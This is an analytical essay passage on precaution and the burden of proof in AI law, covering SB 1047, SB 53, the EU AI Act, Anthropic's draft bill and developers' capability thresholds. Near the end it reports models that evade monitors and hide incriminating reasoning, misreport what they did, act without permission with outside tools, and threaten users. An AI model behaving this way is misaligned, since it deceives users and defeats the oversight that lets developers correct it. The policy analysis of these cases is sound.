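### Steel's reply

The philosopher Daniel Steel defended a version of the precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that Sunstein's paradox arises only if the rule leaves out how serious the harm must be and how much evidence of it is required. A usable rule specifies both, along with the precaution to take. For example, it might require action against anything that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

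Steel added that the precaution has to be proportionate, which for him means it must be consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the rule recommending a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. In his climate change example, continued emissions could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, whereas a carbon tax might slow economic growth but has no comparably plausible route to one. The rule therefore supports the tax and does not forbid it.

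Other precautions would violate the same rule that prompted them. Chlorine in drinking water produces by-products that may cause cancer. Suppose this danger were serious enough to trigger the rule. Ending chlorination without replacing it would spread cholera and typhoid, so the rule would forbid that too. Filtering out the by-products or disinfecting the water another way might be allowed.

Steel's consistency test answers the charge that precaution must contradict itself, but applying it takes a good deal of judgement. People can disagree about which harms count as catastrophes and which mechanisms are plausible. They can also make almost any precaution fail by demanding strong evidence for the danger while accepting a guess about the precaution's side effects, so the test works only if people apply the same standard to both. For example, delaying a careful AI developer might let a careless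 one get ahead. If that is as plausible a route to disaster as releasing the careful developer's model, the delay fails the test, and supporters of precaution need a measure that also binds the careless developer. If it is only a remote possibility, it is no stronger an objection than any other unproven risk.

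## The burden of proof in AI laws and bills

A law can bind careless developers as well as careful ones, but its authors have to decide who must show what, to whom and how convincingly. They also have to decide what happens if nobody does. Lawmakers and companies have given very different answers since 2024. ("SB" stands for Senate Bill, and the three SB rows are Californian.)

| Law or bill | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If nobody does |
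|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first draft | Developer: the model has no hazardous capability | Itself, with a certificate to a state agency | "Reasonably exclude" the possibility | Developer may train the model but must take precautions |
| SB 1047, as passed | Attorney general: the developer was careless or the risk is unreasonable | A court | Ordinary civil standard | Release stands |
| SB 53 | Developer: it has a safety framework and follows it | The public and the state | None for the model's safety | Fines, but the model can stay on sale |
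| EU AI Act | Developer: it has assessed and reduced the largest risks | European Commission | Under the code of practice, risks must be "acceptable" | Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department: a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent | A federal judge | Judge decides without deferring to the department | Release goes ahead |

Unlike American drug law, every law and bill in the table lets a developer put a model on sale before anyone outside the company has agreed that it is safe.

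### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any developer was then known to have used. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, this meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

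A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to a state agency under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Under the first draft, a model not shown to be safe therefore required precautions but was not banned.

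This burden was hard to meet because it applied before the model existed, when there was nothing to test. A developer could meet it by showing that the new model would be no more capable than one already known to lack the hazard, but a company trying to build the world's most capable model could not use this approach.

In April 2024 legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Their marked-up text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also replaced "require" with "authorize", so developers could claim the exemption but did not have to consider it. The test stayed the same, but the new name made it clearer that, by default, a large model was subject to the duties unless its developer chose to claim an exemption and could justify it. Later amendments removed the exemption and applied the duties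 to every covered model.

By the summer, people were arguing about the duties themselves. The bill required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The bill defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty, but opponents often described it as a demand for guarantees. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the "confidence threshold for safety" among the provisions that opponents misrepresented. This exaggeration made the bill sound like a ban, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster.

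In August, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in SB 1047. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from SafeSecureAI, a website that supported the bill, explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, TechCrunch reported that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

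Reasonable assurance depends on how good the evidence about a model is, while reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend and the results are inconclusive. It has taken reasonable care in testing, but it still lacks reasonable assurance that the model is safe. To win a case about the developer's care, the attorney general would have had to show that the company did less than a careful developer would have done, not just that the evidence of safety was weak.

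The final bill kept one rule about the model itself, which barred a developer from releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The burden of proof was also on the state here. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), developers would have faced no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But a court could have acted earlier by ordering a company to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continued selling the model.

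The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them, so it could miss a small model in a dangerous setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but he also wrote that any approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". These statements are compatible only if some evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough to justify acting, and Newsom did not say what that evidence was.

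### SB 53 and SB 813

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him, and their report became the basis for SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

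SB 53 sets no limit on risk. Suppose a company's framework commits it to hold back a model only if tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tests are inconclusive, the company can release the model without violating its framework or the law. SB 53 allows a policy of releasing models that haven't been shown to be dangerous, as long as the company publishes the policy and doesn't lie about the risk. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that several leading companies already followed, which suggests that those companies had to change little.

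SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the means to check. In the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical became "serious, documented concerns". Models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

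Such incidents are positive evidence of a hazard. They are weaker evidence that SB 53 works, since companies and victims can publicise an incident without any law. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs more people who can evaluate models. They disclose that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives the incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

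In September 2026 California added SB 813, which creates independent assessments of AI systems. Under SB 53 the developer produces most of the evidence about its own models, so an outside assessor can find things the developer missed or preferred not to look for. How far an assessment moves the burden of proof depends on its legal effect. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if a state-designated private body had certified their models, which would have moved part of the burden from the developer to the injured person.

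### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers, which it calls providers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but if it doesn't, or if the Commission rejects its arguments, it is subject to the Act's duties for such models.

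Those duties are to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the model from theft, and to report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain. A company that signs the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, also promises to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable by that measure, with a margin for error. When it releases the model, it gives the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states what conditions would invalidate the justification.

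This is close to a safety case, and the developer bears the burden of making it. But the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk and does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. The code still affects who has to prove what, because companies that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has promised them "increased trust". A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show in some other adequate way that it meets the Act's requirements.

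Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if the documents leave questions open, obtain access to the model and test it. It can fine a company that refuses either, so companies gain little by withholding evidence. If the Commission's tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can order the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December the Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

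In Europe, the burden of proof therefore shifts from the provider to the Commission. The provider has to explain why the risk is acceptable, but once the model is on sale, the Commission needs evidence to force changes on the grounds that it is dangerous. "Serious and substantiated concern" is a much lower standard than proof that a disaster will happen, and the Commission can meet it partly with evidence that the provider had to hand over.

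### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could already stop a model without first convincing a judge. The Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity concern, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology but called this concern vague and thought it came from a misunderstanding. LawAI described this as a "de facto licensing regime" and called for Congress to write a proper one.

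Anthropic was by then circulating ideas for a law. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, also from June, set out several grounds on which a government agency might block a model (Anthropic, 2026). One was that an evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. Others were that the developer had not completed the required evaluations, or that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. An agency could thus have blocked a model that had been shown to be dangerous or one that had not been properly evaluated.

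The bill that Anthropic drafted from these ideas leaked in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same numbers. Because serious injuries count as well as deaths, an attack expected to seriously injure 60 people and kill none would be large enough.

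TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either.

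The numbers in Anthropic's draft come from California law, where SB 53 uses them to help define the risks that a company has to plan for and write about. The draft uses them to define the risks that the government can stop, and the word "imminent" narrows these further. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon over the next year is a foreseeable danger, but a judge might well decide it isn't imminent.

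Under the June framework, a company's failure to evaluate its model could itself be a reason to block the model. It could not be one under the reported October test, because the department would still have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have less evidence without the evaluation.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on sale. That is slightly unfair, since the judge would consider a blocking order only where the possible harm was enormous. The better objection is to the standard of proof. When the possible loss is $1 billion or more, a short delay can be justified even if the chance of disaster is only a few percent. A judge who has to find that a catastrophe is imminent will presumably require a much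 higher probability.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, to the complaint that the draft put too high a burden of proof on the department. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the process to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer, and that a government facing a possibly irreversible AI disaster should likewise be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards.

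Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse because it had lost access to its own market in June over a concern it considered mistaken. But a short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would protect a company from a long unjustified ban without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe on the first day. Anthropic's June framework included this option. The company has said it will revise the draft, starting with the parts that override state laws.

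Hashim and others prefer the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July. Both that bill and Anthropic's draft require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A clean result from an evaluator chosen for those reasons would be weak evidence of safety, and the judge would have little other evidence. OpenAI's federal proposal, also from June, does not let evaluators block a release either, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

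### "Evidence-based AI policy"

Many opponents of SB 1047 argued that nobody had shown the danger. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Others thought that laws should wait until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with AI beyond what they can already do with a search engine and ordinary software.

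Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors gave the most careful version of this view in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed that researchers study the marginal risk of AI in each area, and that policymakers draw up a blueprint in advance for how they might respond to possible discoveries.

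A good reason for the high standard is that a law committing a country to one approach is hard to undo, and a mistaken one can do harm for decades while companies organise themselves around it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe mean little, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, no one can calculate whether the benefits of a strict precaution outweigh its drawbacks.

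Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the standard can prevent people from collecting the evidence it demands. Companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from the incident. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudices in its choice of words remain and are harder to detect. A legislature that acts only on existing evidence will neglect risks that companies keep private or that researchers find hard to study.

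Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as when food law bans an ingredient. "Process" regulation governs how they go about it, as when food law requires nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce evidence and usually cost less. They list 15 process measures, including registering large models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent risk assessments. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

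This is much closer to Bommasani's position than the argument over SB 1047 suggests. His high standard applied only to highly committal policy, and in the same article he called for registration, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them. He was later a lead writer of the expert report behind SB 53, which is almost entirely process regulation. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a follow-up article in *Science* by Bommasani, Daniel Ho and others, argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

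They still disagree about rules such as those in SB 1047, which combined process rules, such as safety plans and audits, with a substantive ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The distinction can also make the downsides of process rules look smaller than they are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that a few rich companies fill in but less plausible for a full risk assessment. The Nimrod safety case showed that expensive paperwork can also give people unwarranted confidence.

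### The comparison with tobacco and climate change

Casper and colleagues also argue that calls for more evidence have been misused before. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by promoting doubt about the harm their products did. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess who said them. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from the physicist Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change in 1990, and one is from the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent about SB 1047.

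But the evidence behind those statements was very different. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Average smokers were about ten times as likely to get it as non-smokers. People who asked for more proof by then were disputing a danger that scientists had already shown. As of 2024, no AI model had caused a mass-casualty attack or anything like one. Transformer, an AI policy publication that favours regulation, conceded that year that the lack of evidence for such harm was broadly true.

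Climate change is a closer match. In 1990 scientists understood how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and the UN's climate panel was certain that human emissions were adding to the effect. But it did not expect to find clear evidence of the extra warming in temperature records for at least another ten years. Governments had to act on a prediction or wait for damage that would be hard to reverse. People worried about AI are in a similar position but have a weaker theory, because no one can calculate the effects of a more capable model the way physicists can for more carbon dioxide.

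The most serious problem with the comparison is that Casper and colleagues chose only cases in which the danger turned out to be real. An industry that fears regulation will ask for more evidence whether or not its product is harmful, so we can infer almost nothing about the danger from the request. Sometimes the industry is right. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Manufacturers protested that this did not show a danger to people, and Congress suspended the ban and ordered a warning label and more research. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label requirement.

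The motives of people who ask for a high standard of proof are an equally poor guide to whether that standard is right. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* has 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues object that five of them, including a vice president at Meta, did not disclose their ties to companies. The five should have told readers about these ties, but the ties don't affect whether the argument for a high standard is sound. AI companies also differ from tobacco companies, which publicly denied what their own scientists had told them. The heads of several leading AI companies have warned for years that their products could cause a catastrophe.

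The tobacco comparison does hold in one respect, since the AI companies that gain from delay also control much of the evidence. That is a reason to make them disclose it, but Casper and colleagues could have argued for disclosure without mentioning tobacco. The saccharin case also supports them. Instead of a ban, Congress chose a label and a study, both of which it could reverse, and the study settled the question.

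Casper and colleagues end with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, that a demand for scientific proof is always "a formula for inaction and delay". Such a demand delays regulation only if the product is allowed by default. When the FDA demands proof from drug companies, it delays the drug instead. A high standard of proof favours whoever gains from the default, so people who ask for one should also say which side has to meet it.

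### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face because AI changes quickly while good evidence about its risks appears slowly. Acting too early may commit them to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues describe the dilemma in almost the same terms and present SB 53 as a way to ease it.

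If companies may keep incidents private, a year without reported incidents barely lowers the chance that a model is dangerous. A reporting law that brings most incidents to light makes such a year much better evidence of safety. The law makes it easier both to discover a dangerous model and to trust a harmless one, so a developer who is confident in its models can benefit from it. The benefit disappears if companies don't look for incidents, or if they describe them too vaguely for anyone to learn from.

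Reporting laws do not settle how much evidence is enough, and legislators may be too late if they decide that only once the evidence arrives. Transformer estimated that a new law might take two years to pass after the first clear sign of danger. It proposed agreeing on the response beforehand. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to show that a determined user could not get that advice from it. No restriction would apply until a test found that ability, which should satisfy people who want evidence first. The burden of proof would then pass to the developer.

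If the test that triggers such a rule misses the ability, the burden of proof never shifts, and the model goes on sale as though nobody had any reason for concern. Transformer also argued that it was too early to write particular triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to measure them. It favored requiring companies to write their own triggers and holding them to those.

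## When AI developers act because danger cannot be ruled out

Several AI companies already set such triggers for themselves. These "capability thresholds" are levels of ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger protections. Anthropic sets them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. In 2025, each company put strict protections on one of its models without having concluded that the model had reached a threshold.

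### How a threshold works

In 2025 a model reached Anthropic's weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models below the threshold had the company's baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while those that reached it needed ASL-3 protections.

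The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that Anthropic published with the model, explains how the company decides which safety level applies. Staff test the model, where possible in a version without refusal training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. One team writes a report on the results and another criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision, and the company checks that the protections are in place before release.

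Most of the tests are "rule-out" tests. Any model above the threshold should do well on them, so a model that does badly is probably below it. "Rule-in" tests are harder, and a model that passes one has probably crossed the threshold. If a model does well on the rule-out tests but fails the rule-in tests, nobody knows which side of the threshold it is on.

What happens to such a model depends on how the company words its rule. Under the 95% standard of proof from the earlier example, a rule triggered by "the model has the ability" applies only if the company is at least 95% confident that the model has reached the threshold. A rule triggered by "we cannot rule it out" applies whenever that confidence is above 5%, so it also covers a model with a 50% chance of being over the threshold.

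The wording also affects how much a company tests. A company that runs no tests will never establish that its model has a dangerous ability, so a "has the ability" rule gives it a reason not to test. Under a "cannot rule it out" rule, the same company would have to protect every capable model it hadn't tested. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that four of the eight AI companies they reviewed (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

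Anthropic's rule required the company to act when it could not rule out danger. According to Anthropic, the stricter level was required for a model that had reached a threshold, and also for one the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" it.

A rule to act whenever danger cannot be ruled out will apply to many harmless models, and to more of them as the tests get old. One of Anthropic's tests consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and its threshold was 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already scored higher than the experts, yet Anthropic released it with baseline protections. The company evidently didn't treat that test as decisive, which was sensible, but somebody then has to judge how much each result counts.

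### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 together with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. To test whether the models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. A control group had only the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

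| Test | Anthropic's marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plan, compared with control group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virus task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virus task, five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Concern if the model matches experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

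Opus 4 was within the acceptable range on the weapon plan, but Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out danger. That was reasonable with groups this small, because the same plans would have put Opus 4 above 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. On the other hand, every participant's plan contained critical failures, so none would have worked.

The upper mark was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. Ho and Berg noticed that no model could have reached it if the highest possible score was 100%. Anthropic's alternative mark, which seems to mean a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105%. The trial could therefore have shown that a model was below the threshold, but probably not that it was above.

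The results for Sonnet 4 show how much depended on judgement. The model scored in the uncertain range on both virus tasks, yet Anthropic concluded that it did not need ASL-3. Anthropic relied on the weapon-plan trial and on Deloitte's experts, who questioned the models for three days and thought Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4.

The system card and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) give two main reasons for treating Opus 4 differently. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also wanted practice in running the stronger protections, so it had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to put them on its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that they were necessary.

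Anthropic then said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could not clearly rule this out. It had shown neither that the model was safe nor that it was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, even though they found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, partly because none of the tests involved physical laboratory work. They argued that a model that does badly on such tests is probably harmless in this respect, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

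### What the protections covered

ASL-3 was narrower than its name suggests. Its main safeguard was a set of separate AI models that checked users' questions and Claude's answers and blocked a small range of material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. In addition to filtering, it searched past conversations for misuse, paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and planned to fix its filters within days or weeks of discovering one.

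The other half of ASL-3 was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that stored them, since a thief would have to move a very large file. The company did not claim it could keep out a determined government.

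These protections can get in the way of legitimate work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that in 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter on a later model, Claude Fable 5, to block far fewer harmless requests. The precaution began because evidence about Opus 4 was missing, and it became a lasting inconvenience for biologists. Anthropic could reduce that inconvenience without abandoning the precaution.

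### How the press reported it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was unusually clear when he told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo quoted him in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* and wrote that the newest models "might" be able to help terrorists. Crouse (2025) was just as careful in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, writing that Opus 4 hadn't technically passed the threshold.

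The subheading of Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* presented the uncertainty as a finding by calling Opus 4 "a model it classified as risky", although the article quotes Anthropic's more cautious wording. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* made a different mistake. It presented ASL-3 as Anthropic's response to a test in which Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair, but that test had nothing to do with the decision.

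### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which under its framework means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says "we do not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach".

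This wording is weaker than Anthropic's. A lack of definitive evidence that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon cannot be a reason for precaution, because there is no such evidence about pocket calculators either. The reason has to be that the danger was plausible. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, came closer to saying so. According to Fortune (2025), he could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. These included training the agent to refuse dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review.

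Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), left out the uncertainty, although the article's first sentence said only that the model "might" raise the risk. OpenAI kept the uncertainty when it released GPT-5 the following month, again reporting that it had no definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution.

### From "cannot rule out" to a positive finding

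In August 2026 OpenAI reached the same kind of conclusion about the hacking abilities of Astra, a model still in development, and this time more testing settled the question within a month. OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

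On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as the use of isolated test environments, and began monitoring what the model did in training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

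By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, based on evidence described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in browser software. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as someone opened a file in the browser.

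Evidence like this is easier to interpret than the biology results because a working attack on a real browser directly demonstrates the ability in question. Someone with a good written plan for a weapon would still have to complete several difficult steps to produce one.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. This was consistent with its policy, which allows the release of a model above the capability threshold once the safeguards are strong enough. After the finding, the argument was therefore about whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safety training and get hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor. The company also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its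 predecessor at keeping incriminating content out of its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Other decisions in 2026 were based on evidence of danger from the start. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in software. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. MacRumors (2026) explains that Anthropic limited access because the model could exploit flaws as well as find them. Since its abilities were also useful for defence, the company restricted who could use it instead of withholding it from everyone.

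Biology was not the reason, and the evidence on biological risk was still unclear. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that people who used Mythos Preview in a planning trial about viruses made 4.3 critical failures on average. That is still a lot, though fewer than the average of 6.6 for people who used an earlier Claude model.

In September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. In the Journal's own article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor.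 It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI had therefore demonstrated a hazard. It did not claim to have shown how much harm the model would cause, and it didn't need to. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely, and that OpenAI confirmed it "didn't quite meet the bar". The burden of proof was on those who wanted to release the model, and the test results were a good reason to think they couldn't meet it. These results were a stronger reason to stop than a lack of evidence would have been, because the previous model had done better on the same points, so OpenAI knew that better results were possible.

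### Who decides when the rule applies

The obvious criticism of all these decisions is that the company that makes the rule also applies it. Perrigo pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic alone judged whether it had complied with its policy, and that the only penalty for breaking the policy was damage to its reputation.

Calling a protection provisional gives the company more discretion. Under the rule Anthropic described, ASL-3 was required for any model the company could not place far enough below the threshold. Its account of Opus 4 fits that description, so the protections appear to have been compulsory. Yet Anthropic presented them as a "precautionary, provisional action" that went beyond what it was sure the model needed, and said it might remove them later. If the step was voluntary, the company could decide differently about the next model in the same position.

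A good defence of the label is that it accurately described the evidence, since claiming that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold would have been false. A precaution taken for lack of evidence ought to be reversible. But under the European Commission's version of precaution, someone should also find the missing evidence. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 but set no date for an answer, and OpenAI repeated the same wording from one product to the next.

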